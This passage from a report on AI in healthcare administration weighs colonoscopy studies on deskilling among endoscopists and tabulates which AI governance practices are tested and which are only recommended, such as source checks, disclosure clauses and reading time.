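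*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and the study measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the initial 31.9% after adjustment for differences between patients.

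The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that AI-supported training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though it included only six doctors.

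The colonoscopy studies did not measure managers. Board members seldom vote on closures, so they have little practised skill to lose, unlike colonoscopists, who use the same visual skill hundreds of times a year. The concern about deskilling applies better to analysts and planners. *Ontological deskilling* describes one proposed mechanism, in which people get less practice because they supervise a task they used to perform. An example would be a planner who used to read every consultation response and now reads summaries. She might lose the habit of noticing odd remarks, or she might use the time to visit the hill road, and the colonoscopy studies don't show which is more likely.

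A hospital can protect its staff's independent judgement with a few days' work each year. An analyst could make one forecast by hand before seeing the AI's, and a planner could read 100 randomly chosen responses in full before opening the summary. Comparing the results would also test the AI.

### Tested practices and recommended ones

Published guidance seldom separates practices that have been tested from those that seem sensible. For example, Aldosari's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) proposes a governance roadmap that covers data, validation, accountability, monitoring and staff training. Aldosari based the roadmap on a narrative review and didn't test it in a hospital. The table includes three practices from earlier parts of the report because they have the most experimental support.

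| Practice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people which data a model used | Tested | Smaller forecasting errors in online experiments |
| Warning reviewers how reliable each AI recommendation is | Tested | Higher scores in one trial with 72 physicians |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested | Mixed effects on accuracy |
| Planting errors to measure reviewers | Partly tested | Experiments exposed mistakes but didn't show that tests reduce them |
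| Regular work without AI | Recommended | Colonoscopy studies that disagree about loss of skill |
| Deciding first whether to use AI | Recommended | Hoffmann's proposal |
| Disclosure duties in contracts | Recommended | False citations in Newfoundland and Labrador |
| Labels, approved tools and logs | Recommended | PwC's findings in Tromsø |
| One named person who checks every source | Recommended | PwC's findings in Tromsø |
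| An opponent from outside the project | Recommended | Reasoning about how teams defend their plans |
| Guaranteed reading time | Recommended | PwC's findings, and larger errors under time pressure in one experiment |
| Publishing data, weights and dissent | Recommended | PwC on weights; British officials have studied transparency records |
| Written reasons for agreeing and disagreeing | Recommended | Reasoning about who has to justify what |
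| Measures and triggers set in advance | Recommended | Nashoba shows what a state can track, not that triggers work |

A practice labelled "recommended" can still be reliable. Looking up a reference shows whether it exists, and no randomised trial is needed to confirm that. The "recommended" label matters more for practices whose effect depends on how people react, such as labels, opponents and written reasons, because these could fail or backfire without anyone noticing. A small hospital that can't adopt every practice should probably start with the source check and the contract clauses, which take only a few days' work and don't depend on how people react.
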